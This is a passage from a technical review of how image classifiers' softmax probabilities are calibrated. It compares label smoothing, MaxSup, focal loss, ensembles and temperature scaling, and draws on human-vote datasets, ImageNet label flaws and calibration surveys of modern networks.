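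A test with *knowledge distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the softmax values of a larger "teacher", including the small values on wrong classes, showed that the lost information is useful. On handwritten digits, a teacher with a test error of 0.67% produced a student with an error of 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing lowered its own error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%.

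Zhou, Wei and colleagues try to avoid this loss by giving the removed probability $\alpha$ to extra, virtual classes. With ten real classes, they add ten virtual ones that share the $\alpha$, and the wrong real classes keep a target of zero. After training, they discard the virtual outputs and apply the softmax to the rest. A ResNeXt-29 network trained this way reached 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 78.2% with label smoothing and 76.5% with plain labels, and they report better calibration at every strength they tried. In their drawings of the features, airplanes and birds stay closer together than they do after label smoothing. But because every wrong real class has a target of zero, the best gap between the labelled class and the runner-up on a memorized image is infinite again.

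### MaxSup and confident mistakes

Label smoothing has another weakness, on images that the network gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that it made networks overconfident on misclassified examples. Average confidence can still go down, because most predictions are right. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, offer an explanation. They show that smoothing a label is the same as adding this penalty to the ordinary loss:

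$$\alpha\,\bigl(z_{\text{label}} - \bar z\bigr)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of all the logits. If the labelled class is on top, the penalty reduces its lead. If another class is on top, the penalty still pushes the labelled class down, away from the class that is wrongly beating it. Their remedy, Max Suppression, puts the highest logit in place of $z_{\text{label}}$, so the penalty always falls on whichever class is winning.

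The gradients suggest that a network trained with label smoothing still corrects its mistakes, only a little more slowly, whereas Zhou, Li and colleagues say that smoothing reinforces them. Suppose a training image gets 60% for a wrong class and 30% for the labelled one, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The difference between the loss's slopes for the two classes' logits, which sets how fast a training step closes the gap between them, is 1.3 under the ordinary loss, 1.2 with label smoothing and 1.4 with MaxSup.

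Their experiments mostly measure accuracy. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer got 74.2% right with plain labels, 75.9% with label smoothing and 76.1% with MaxSup. When they kept only the part of the smoothing penalty that acts on classes above the labelled one, accuracy dropped to 73.6%, so that part does seem harmful. They also tested calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | ECE | Test loss |
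|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.0% | 1.82 |
| Label smoothing | 15.8% | 1.48 |
| MaxSup | 14.5% | 1.77 |

MaxSup had slightly lower calibration error than label smoothing, but its test loss was barely better than with plain labels. Test loss depends on the true class's probability even when that class isn't ranked first, so this result gives little reason to think that MaxSup makes the runner-up's probability more accurate. The paper's text and table give different figures, but the order is the same in both.

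MaxSup preserves more detail within each class than label smoothing. On ImageNet's training images, a measure of feature variation within a class was 0.31 after plain training, 0.26 after label smoothing and 0.29 after MaxSup. However, once a network classifies a training image correctly, MaxSup and label smoothing apply the same penalty, so the loss is lowest at the same logit gap of 4.5 between the correct class and every wrong class. Where the same kind of image appears under several labels, MaxSup also shrinks the difference between the top two probabilities by $\alpha$. If the true probabilities are 52% and 48% and $\alpha$ is 0.1, its loss is lowest when the two predicted probabilities are equal.

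### Focal loss and penalties on the logits

Focal loss, which came from object detection, leaves the labels alone and reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies with confidence. If $q$ is the softmax value of the labelled class, the loss is

$$-(1-q)^\gamma \log q$$

With $\gamma = 3$ and $q = 0.9$, the push on the labelled class's logit is about 260 times weaker than under cross-entropy. The gap can still grow without limit, but more slowly. In the example with one shirt and one T-shirt, the gap reaches about 3 after 10,000 steps, compared with 9.2 under cross-entropy.

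Focal loss can make a network underconfident, a problem that label smoothing mostly avoids. If a class is correct 90% of the time and the network is trained on enough examples to learn that, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of about 65%. In practice, this underconfidence offsets the overconfidence from memorizing labels, and whether the two balance depends on the data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, focal loss reduced a ResNet-50's calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 5.9% to 3.9%. On photographs of 200 bird species, where many classes look alike, it raised a ResNet-101's calibration error from 6.8% to 8.4%.

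Several other methods penalize the outputs directly. A confidence penalty rewards the network for spreading its softmax values more evenly. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the logits' absolute values, while the *logit penalty* that Zhou, Li and colleagues tested uses the sum of their squares. The logit penalty increased a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4% to 76.7%, but made its features less useful for classifying CIFAR-10 images. A simple classifier trained on those features was 72.4% accurate, compared with 81.4% for features from plain training and 81.0% for features from MaxSup.

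Liu and colleagues argue that label smoothing, focal loss and the confidence penalty all pull every logit towards the same value, even when the gaps between them are already small. Their alternative penalizes only gaps above a margin, which they set to 6 or 10 depending on the dataset. On the bird photographs, calibration error was 2.8% with the margin, 5.2% with label smoothing and 5.6% with the confidence penalty. A margin of 10 still permits odds of 22,000 to 1, so the margin limits extreme confidence but gives little information about the correct gap for a given bird.

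The formulas for these losses make it possible to work out what each one rewards. The table assumes ten classes. The second column gives the best gap on an image that the network sees once, with one label. The last two columns apply when the network sees many images of the same kind, 90% of them labelled as one class and 10% as another:

| Loss | Best gap, one label | Best output at 90% and 10% | Odds |
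|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no limit | 90% and 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 4.5 | 82% and 10% | 8.2 to 1 |
| MaxSup, 0.1 | 4.5 | 81% and 11% | 7.4 to 1 |
| Margin of 6 | 6 | 88% and 10% | 8.8 to 1 |
| Confidence penalty, 0.1 | 10 | 88% and 12% | 7.3 to 1 |
| L1 penalty, 0.05 | 5.1 | 85% and 5% | 17 to 1 |
| Focal loss, 3 | no limit | 65% and 35% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Virtual classes | no limit | 90% and 10% | 9 to 1 |

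None of the gaps in the second column depends on which wrong class suits the image. So if a network memorizes a single label, none of these losses trains it to rank a plausible second class above an absurd one. Any such ranking must come from what the network learned on other images. A lower top score can also mislead. The L1 penalty, for example, moves five percentage points from each of the top two classes to classes that are never right. This lowers confidence from 90% to 85% but nearly doubles the odds of the top class against the runner-up.

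### Mixup and averaging several networks

Mixup's blended labels include a second class, which comes from a randomly chosen partner image. A shirt is paired with a truck about as often as with a T-shirt, so the label describes the blend rather than any ambiguity in the original photograph. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that networks trained with mixup were significantly better calibrated than those trained in the usual way. Because mixup also changes the labels, Zhou, Li and colleagues switched it off in their main comparisons of label smoothing and MaxSup.

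Unlike the methods above, averaging the softmax values of several networks, an *ensemble*, lowers the confidence on some images and leaves it unchanged on others. The average can't be more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident only where they disagree about the top class. For the same chow, one of Leventi-Peetz and Östreich's two dog-or-cat classifiers gave 88% to "dog" and the other gave 76% to "cat". Their average is 56% "dog" and 44% "cat", which is much more sensible given the disagreement. On a picture where both networks gave 88% to "dog", the average would still be 88%, whereas a single temperature would change the confidence on both pictures or on neither.

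Averaging repairs the split only if the ensemble's members disagree more on ambiguous images. Nakkiran and Bansal's preliminary experiments suggest that networks trained on fresh samples do. But the members of an ensemble usually share one training set and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the images. If they all memorize the same label for an ambiguous image, they will all be wrong on similar images. Averaging also lowers confidence and tends to raise accuracy, so members that are well calibrated on their own can form an underconfident ensemble. According to Liu and colleagues, ensembles improve both accuracy and calibration, but they require a lot of computation for large networks and datasets.

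### Is it better to train plainly and correct afterwards?

Most of the calibration figures for these training methods compare them with an uncorrected plain network. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), argue that this is the wrong comparison, because anyone who cares about calibration can correct the plain network too. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on newsgroup posts, five times with each loss, and measured calibration error before and after temperature scaling:

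| Data | | Plain | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | before | 3.03% | 1.84% | 1.85% | 1.01% |
| | after | 0.72% | 1.35% | 1.22% | 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | before | 6.43% | 2.72% | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| | after | 0.95% | 2.54% | 2.71% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | before | 19.53% | 2.27% | 8.07% | 2.34% |
| | after | 1.35% | 1.37% | 3.92% | 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | before | 20.82% | 5.85% | 13.31% | 3.82% |
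| | after | 3.11% | 5.22% | 2.71% | 3.77% |

Plain training was worst in every row before the correction and best in three of the four after it, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. On newsgroup posts, the L1 penalty was best after the correction. Wang and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions at a similar confidence. With it, plain training had the lowest average error on all four datasets.

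Focal loss also cost accuracy, which fell from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on the newsgroup posts.

The reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 help explain the result. After temperature scaling, the plain network's points lay close to the diagonal, but the networks trained with label smoothing, the L1 penalty or focal loss were still overconfident on the images where their confidence was lowest. Their best temperatures were slightly below 1 (0.76 for focal loss), which means their confidence had to be raised overall. Raising the temperature would have improved calibration on the low-confidence images and worsened it on the rest. Training had matched average confidence to average accuracy, but the differences in confidence between images were still wrong.

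Wang and colleagues trace this to lost information about which images are hard. They measured each training image's difficulty by the point in training after which the network always classified it correctly, since networks tend to learn easy images first. After plain training, the highest logits covered a wide range, and the values for images learned early and late overlapped only partly. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty squeezed the logits into a narrow band, where easy and hard images had similar values. This closely resembles what Müller and colleagues found for the gap between airplanes and dogs. A temperature can shrink differences between images, but it can't restore differences that training has removed.

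A fair objection to the experiment is that Wang and colleagues chose each method's strength to give the lowest calibration error *before* correction, and a weaker setting might have done better afterward. They also tried other strengths of label smoothing, with the best possible temperature for each, and found that more smoothing made the final calibration worse. In another test, they used a loss that encourages overconfidence by giving more weight to images on which the network is already confident. With a fitted temperature for each, networks trained with this loss were better calibrated than plainly trained ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but worse on SVHN.

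All of these figures cover only the top class, so they don't show whether plain training followed by a correction also assigns the right probability to the second-ranked class. They also come from fairly small networks. The newer virtual classes may be an exception to Wang and colleagues' rule, since Zhou, Wei and colleagues report that they still do better than plain labels and label smoothing after temperature scaling. This is plausible because virtual classes leave the gaps between real classes free to vary. Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, so it doesn't show whether their margin would still do better after it. With plain training and one fitted temperature, Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 1.9% on 200 bird species. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-101 had a higher error of 2.8% with the margin, but the two groups used different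 networks and training procedures.

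## Tests where the right probabilities are known or people disagree

An experimenter can show that a particular gap between two classes is wrong by generating inputs from a formula that fixes the true class probabilities, or by asking many people to label the same picture.

### Data from a known formula

Xie trained networks on single-number inputs. A coin flip determines which of two classes an input belongs to, and the number is then drawn from that class's bell curve. Bayes' rule gives the true class probability for every input, and Xie compared it with the softmax output at several points in training.

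In the easiest of three tasks, the two bell curves are centered at 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correct logit gap in favor of the second class is $3x - 4.5$, which is 0 for an input of 1.5 and 4.5 for an input of 3. After 100 batches of training data, the network's output was nearly identical to the true probability. So a softmax network trained with cross-entropy can learn to give two classes equal probability where they are equally likely and to strongly favor one where it is much more likely.

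In the other two tasks, the first class has a standard deviation of 2. This makes it the likelier class at both extremes, while the second class is likelier in between. If the second class's center is $m$, the correct gap in favor of the first class is

$$\frac{(x-m)^2}{2} - \frac{x^2}{8} - \log 2$$

With $m = 1$, the gap changes sign near −0.2 and again near 2.8, and the network was reasonably accurate after 1,000 batches. With $m = 3$, the sign changes near 1.6 and 6.4. The network learned the first change within 1,000 batches, but its output was still far from correct after 10,000. Xie suggests this is because the training data contain very few inputs around the second change. This is consistent with the formula, which puts about one input in 18 beyond the second change when $m = 1$, but only about one in 2,000 when $m = 3$. For an input of 8, the correct output is 98% for the first class,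 but a network that has not learned the second change would give the other class the higher probability.

These tests show that the softmax and the loss don't force a wrong gap, but the tasks are much easier than classifying photographs. Most inputs in Xie's tasks have many training examples of both labels nearby, while a new photograph has few, like an input of 8. *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021) extends the method to inputs made of many numbers. The experimenters build each input from two numbers drawn from a bell curve that depends on the class, so Bayes' rule still gives the true probability.

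### Fifty votes for each photograph

No formula gives the true class probabilities for real photographs, and the closest substitute is a large number of human votes. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected votes for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to create a dataset called CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each person classified 200 images by clicking one of ten labels around the picture. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 votes, or about 51 per image.

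Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, since people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of clearly different objects. Even at this resolution, about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

The researchers then trained eight network designs in the usual way on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and compared the outputs with the votes. They used cross-entropy, with each class's share of the votes in place of the one-hot label. A drop of 0.1 in this cross-entropy means the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the votes fell by 0.1.

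Next, they trained each network further on 9,000 of the 10,000 test images and tested it on the other 1,000, rotating until they had tested on every image. The table gives the cross-entropy against the votes for three of the designs:

| Further training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Original one-hot labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
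| Average votes for the image's class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Votes for the image itself | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| One vote, drawn afresh each time | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Training on the votes brought every network much closer to people's answers on images it hadn't trained on. Part of the improvement comes from learning which classes people confuse in general, such as cats and dogs. But training on each image's own votes worked better than training on class averages, so the networks also learned something about which particular images are ambiguous. Label smoothing and the other modified losses can't supply that information.

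The last row helps to explain the poor fit. In that test, the network trained on one-hot labels, but each time an image came up, the researchers drew a new label at random from its votes. Images that people disagreed about therefore appeared with conflicting labels, like the blurry shirt photograph described earlier. The loss and the softmax were the same as in the second row and only the labels differed, so for these networks, much of the mismatch with people evidently came from having one fixed label per image.

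Training on the votes made the networks slightly worse at predicting the original labels. PyramidNet's cross-entropy against those labels was 0.13 after training on the votes and 0.11 after training on the labels. We would expect this if the network now gives some probability to a second class on images where people disagree.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a network matched the votes. The most accurate of the eight designs, Shake-Shake, wasn't among the three that matched the votes best. Averaging the outputs of all eight gave a cross-entropy of 0.41, which was lower (better) than any single network's but higher than training on the votes achieved.

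In another experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on either the votes or the original labels. The networks trained on votes were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. They also did about 5% better on "second-best accuracy", which compares the network's second choice with people's. Few other results are directly about the second choice.

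### How a calibrated model can get a tie wrong

All those results are averages, so they don't show how often a network was nearly certain about a picture that split people evenly. Suppose half of the voters call a picture a cat and half call it a dog, while a model gives 98% to "cat" and 2% to "dog". The votes imply a logit gap of log(50/50) = 0, while the model's gap is log(98/2) ≈ 3.9. With about 51 votes, an even split is compatible with underlying shares between roughly 36% and 64%, or gaps between −0.6 and 0.6, so the difference is much too large to be explained by the limited number of voters.

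The model can still pass a calibration test, like the earlier one that was calibrated at 95% despite ten ambiguous pictures. Suppose it gives the same 98% and 2% to 100 pictures. People are unanimous about 96 of them and evenly split on the other four, and the test label for each picture is the answer of one randomly chosen voter. On average, the results are:

| Pictures | Votes for the top class | Model's confidence | Top class right | Error in confidence |
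|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100% | 98% | 96 times | 2 points too low |
| 4 | 50% | 98% | 2 times | 48 points too high |
| All 100 | 98% | 98% | 98 times | 0 points |

The 96 small errors add up to 192 points, as do the four large ones, so they cancel and the expected calibration error is zero. Grouping the pictures by how people voted, instead of by the model's confidence, would reveal these errors.

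Calibration limits how common such errors can be. A model is wrong on at least half of the ties, so if it is calibrated at confidence $c$, ties can make up at most $2(1-c)$ of the pictures at that confidence. The limit is 4% at 98% confidence and 40% at 80% confidence.

### Majority labels penalize a correct split

The example assumes that the test label comes from a random voter, but datasets with several votes per item often keep only the majority's answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes calibration tests misleading. A classifier that reports the exact vote shares for every item would have an accuracy of 100%, because its top class is always the majority's choice. On items where people split 60 to 40, its confidence would be 60%, but passing the test would require 100%, so it would count as underconfident by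 40 points.

Baan and colleagues showed this on a language task. Given one sentence, people decide whether a second sentence is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes for each item and includes only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In one item, the first sentence says that a woman crafts a design on a loom, and the second says that she is sewing. The votes were 35 for correct, 34 for incorrect and 31 for neither.

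They compared the imaginary classifier with RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained on this task, before and after temperature scaling. The last row of the table gives the average share of probability that would have to move between classes to match the votes:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
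| Expected calibration error | 14% | 3% | 25% |
| Same order of classes as the votes | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Average distance from the votes | 26% | 22% | 0% |

The classifier with the correct probabilities has the worst calibration error of the three. Temperature scaling removes most of RoBERTa's calibration error but hardly brings its outputs closer to the votes. Baan and colleagues found that scaling left fewer very large errors but also fewer items on which RoBERTa matched the votes almost exactly. On average, the outputs went from too concentrated to too spread out. Scaling also gave noticeable probability to the third-ranked class, which the voters rarely chose.

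Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, on the test data, which favored temperature scaling. Even so, the scaled model was far less accurate than an estimate from 20 of the 100 voters.

The problem comes more from the majority labels than from calibration error itself. If the test label for each item were a random voter's answer, the classifier that reports exact vote shares would have an average confidence of 75% and be right 75% of the time, so it would have no calibration error. But random labels wouldn't expose the four ties in the example above. To do that, we need to compare each output with the votes for that item, as Baan and colleagues recommend. The choice of labels also affects temperature scaling, as Tao and colleagues' two fitted temperatures for CIFAR-10 show.

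### When the votes are not the true probabilities

One could object that votes measure what people think rather than how often each class is the right label. Baan and colleagues partly agree, noting that careless annotators add noise and that one set of votes may combine groups who answer differently. In the loom example, some voters may count weaving as a kind of sewing while others don't, so each person could be quite sure of the answer even though the group is divided.

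People can also fail to recognize something that has a definite answer. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" that actually shows a sidewinder, a species that looks nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If non-experts had voted, they might have split evenly, and a network that gave 98% to "sidewinder" would have looked overconfident. But the annotators relied on where the picture came from, so the example doesn't show that a network could justify 98% from the pixels alone.

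Careless clicks matter most for pictures on which voters almost all agree. In CIFAR-10H, each person labeled about ten obvious images as attention checks and could get two wrong and still pass. Suppose 49 of 51 voters correctly call a picture a truck and two click "ship" by accident. If a network gives "ship" a probability of one in a million, those two clicks add 0.54 to its cross-entropy on that picture. Some of the mismatch between the networks and the votes could therefore come from the voters' mistakes. An even split is much harder to explain this way, because about half of the voters would have to make the same mistake.

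Even where the votes are reliable, a network could in principle use details that people miss. Checking a gap of 3.9 on such pictures therefore also requires measuring how often each label is right.

### ImageNet classes with two names for the same thing

Some pairs of ImageNet classes are essentially duplicates, so both labels fit the same images equally well. *Are we done with ImageNet?* lists several, including "laptop" and "notebook", and "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, explain how the second pair arose. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, which defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire. The people who checked the images missed the distinction, so both classes contain sunglasses.

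*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) accepts either name as correct for such pairs, and notes that a cassette player and a tape player often can't be reliably told apart in a photograph. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) proposes merging 42 categories into others, including both "African elephant" and "Indian elephant" into "tusker". This supports the suspicion that VGG-16's top two names for the elephant photograph both fit, but it doesn't show that the gap between their probabilities was wrong.

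Many other images have several valid labels because they show several objects. Volkov and colleagues relabeled all 50,000 validation images, using trained annotators assisted by AI models, and found more than one valid label on 33.3% of them. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. Only 57% of the images have exactly one valid label, and that label matches the original.

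Estimates of the share of images with several labels depend heavily on the method. Volkov and colleagues list four earlier efforts, with estimates from 11.0% to 21.6%, and attribute their own higher figure to initially looking for nearly every object. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share at about 16% for the original validation set and 48% for ImageNetV2, a later test set meant to imitate it. Kisel and colleagues found that several earlier studies had reviewed 57% of the validation images but agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole set.

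### Networks learn how the labels were chosen

If a photograph shows a desktop computer, a monitor and a keyboard, all three labels are valid. But a network learns to predict the one that was recorded, and the picture may contain clues to it. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and asked people only whether each picture showed the named object. A search for "desktop computer" could easily return different-looking pictures from a search for "monitor", even if nearly all of them show both objects.

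To test for such clues, *Are we done with ImageNet?* compares real networks with an imaginary one that picks a valid label at random. On images labelled "desktop computer", the random picker would match the original label 29.9% of the time. VGG-16 matched it 60.0% of the time, and Noisy Student, a much more accurate network, matched it 71.1% of the time. A network could do well on one class by always favouring that label, but the best networks also beat the random picker across 253 often-ambiguous classes, which is hard to explain unless they had learned how the labels were chosen.

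*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports a similar result. On 650 of 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. Networks still predicted the ImageNet label much more often than picking one of the objects at random would.

Networks seem to learn some of the labelling mistakes too. EVA-02, the most accurate network in Volkov and colleagues' comparison, agreed with the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. Their other figures imply that at most 42,570 of those agreements can come from images where the original label is valid. The network must therefore have repeated the original label on at least 1,370 (a third) of the 4,150 images where that label was judged wrong. Some of those labels may be right, because the annotators weren't wildlife experts.

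So a wide gap between "desktop computer" and "monitor" may be correct, like the one between the dog and the tennis ball. It could still be wrong on photographs from another source, where ImageNet's labelling habits don't apply.

Clues to the recorded label may be weaker for two names of the same object. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to written class names and doesn't need training on ImageNet's labels, on the training images for "laptop" and "notebook". Each row of the table gives its first choices for one class:

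| Original label | "Laptop" first | "Notebook" first | Another class first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

When OpenCLIP chose one of the two names, it matched the original label about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. To be calibrated between the two names on these images, it would need to give its preferred name an average of 62% of their combined probability, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.5. A typical gap of 3.9 would be far too wide. Kisel and colleagues report only which class ranked first, so OpenCLIP's actual gaps are unknown. A network trained on ImageNet's labels might also tell the two classes apart more often.

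## Surveys of trained models on held-out images

With one label per image, researchers can measure the gap between a network's average confidence and its accuracy, but they can't tell whether its confidence on a particular image is right. Surveys of this gap across many trained networks show that overconfidence is common, but some of the most accurate image classifiers of the early 2020s are underconfident.

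### From small networks to vision transformers

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. Neural networks, which were small at the time, were among the few methods whose probabilities needed no correction. Boosted decision trees kept their probabilities too far from 0 and 1. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities too close to 0 and 1 because it treats related evidence as independent and so counts it more than once.

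*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest of the leading image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions. These included vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that the image networks of that time, much larger than earlier ones, were overconfident, and calibration had seemed likely to keep getting worse as accuracy improved. Larger size and distribution shift also harmed the calibration of the newest models less than that of older networks. Neither size nor the amount of training data fully explained the improvement, so Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture mattered a great deal.

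*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2024) criticizes both studies for covering only a few designs, noting that Guo and colleagues varied only the depth and width of one type of network.

### Underconfidence on ImageNet

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks on ImageNet's validation images, setting aside a tenth of the images to fit corrections. The older designs were a vision transformer, a Swin transformer and ResNet-50. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

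All three newer networks were underconfident. Across the six, higher accuracy went with higher calibration error, and this held whether the researchers used 15, 25 or 50 bins. The figures for two of the networks, before and after temperature scaling, are:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

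If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%, more than nine points below its accuracy. That is a larger error than the 5.5 points Guo and colleagues measured for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, only in the other direction. But a single temperature removed most of it, and ConvNeXt ended up better calibrated than the vision transformer. Somebody who chose between the two by their uncorrected calibration error would have picked the network that was worse on both counts after correction. (Not every network responds this well. None of the four corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried made much difference to the Swin transformer.)

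Hekler and colleagues list the architecture, the training data, and training methods such as data augmentation as possible causes of the newer networks' underconfidence, but they tested finished networks that differ in all of these at once. Finding the cause would require retraining the networks with one change at a time, which they considered too expensive. The newer networks all trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with over 20,000 classes, before training on the usual thousand. The larger dataset can't fully explain their underconfidence, because the vision transformer also trained on it and was much better calibrated before correction.

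Older designs can still be overconfident when trained today. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing. One was a version of VGG16 that sorts garments into broad groups and then into specific classes, which helps it distinguish similar items such as shirts and T-shirts. It was more accurate than the other network, GoogLeNet, but markedly overconfident and less well calibrated. The networks differ in depth, layout and number of weights, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap in calibration.

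Underconfidence can also come from the scale of the scores. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, scores each match between a picture and a class name with a cosine, a number between −1 and 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, put these raw scores through a softmax and got nearly equal probabilities for all classes, even on pictures that CLIP classified correctly. Two cosines can't differ by more than 2, so the softmax can't make one class more than 7.4 times as probable as another. Dividing the scores by a small temperature widens the gaps between them.

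### Corrupted photographs and new collections

Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption to the validation images, including fog, blur and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. As severity increased, calibration error rose in the older networks but fell in the newer ones, even though the newer ones made more mistakes.

That sounds better than it is. Corruption usually lowers accuracy by more than it lowers confidence, which pushes any network towards overconfidence. A network that starts out underconfident gets closer to the diagonal for a while, because the two errors partly cancel. The same cancellation explains why a correction can backfire. These made-up numbers describe a network that is eight points underconfident on clean photographs:

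| Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| Badly corrupted | 60% | 60% | 69% |

The correction is perfect on the clean photographs but worsens calibration on the corrupted ones, where the network needed no correction. Something similar happened to EVA. Temperature scaling raised its calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level of severity and by 3.4 points at the fifth. The other three corrections also made its calibration worse at both levels. At the first two levels, however, corrections still helped the newer networks.

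Corruptions made by software might be unrepresentative, so Hekler and colleagues repeated the test on two collections of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new pictures gathered by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. In both tests, the corrections were fitted on ordinary ImageNet images. They greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. They worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. Calibration improved on both collections for the ResNet and the vision transformer, though less on ImageNet-A.

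This difference between old and new networks makes sense. If a network is overconfident, its correction lowers confidence, and a shift that adds overconfidence only increases the need for that correction. A correction that raises confidence is riskier, because the shift may already have removed the underconfidence it was meant to fix. Even so, the newer networks had lower calibration error than the older ones after correction, including under severe shifts. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use. That seems reasonable for mild shifts, but the ImageNet-A result is a good reason to check the temperature on some labelled images from the setting where the network will be used.

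The comparison on ImageNet-A is also somewhat unfair to the ResNet-50, because the dataset consists of images that a network of the same design misclassified. A network that is wrong on nearly every image will be overconfident, however well calibrated it usually is.

### Medical scans

Most hospitals don't have millions of labelled scans, so they often start from a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and continue training on their own images. Hekler and colleagues did this with four networks (ResNet, the vision transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT), using breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, close-up photographs of skin lesions, and retinal scans.

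Unlike on ImageNet, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Corrections worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ordinary pictures, but less well on the other three datasets. A shortage of data may explain this for the 780 ultrasounds, but not for the more than 100,000 retinal scans. Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, were the most reliable here, while more flexible ones had done better on ImageNet.

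When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, calibration error rose together with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the newer networks' good behavior on corrupted ImageNet pictures came from their training, particularly on huge numbers of similar images, rather than their architecture. This weakens Minderer and colleagues' case for architecture but doesn't refute it, because ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error of the four networks on corrupted skin photographs, well below ResNet's, after the same kind of retraining.

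Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, found underconfidence in networks that classify brain scans as one of three kinds of tumor or "no tumor". The dataset has 7,200 scans, and nearly half have a near-duplicate. An early version of the project split the scans at random, so the training set contained near-copies of test scans, and accuracy was 98.9%. After Sharma kept each scan and its near-duplicates on the same side of the split, accuracy was about 96%. Near-duplicates can also distort calibration figures, since a network is usually correct and confident on images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

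Sharma trained a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 five times each. Temperature scaling cut the average calibration error from 6.6% to 2.0% for the transformer and from 7.2% to 1.6% for the ResNet. The fitted temperature averaged 0.62. At that temperature, a confidence of 92.5% rises to 99.1% when the other three classes share the remainder equally.

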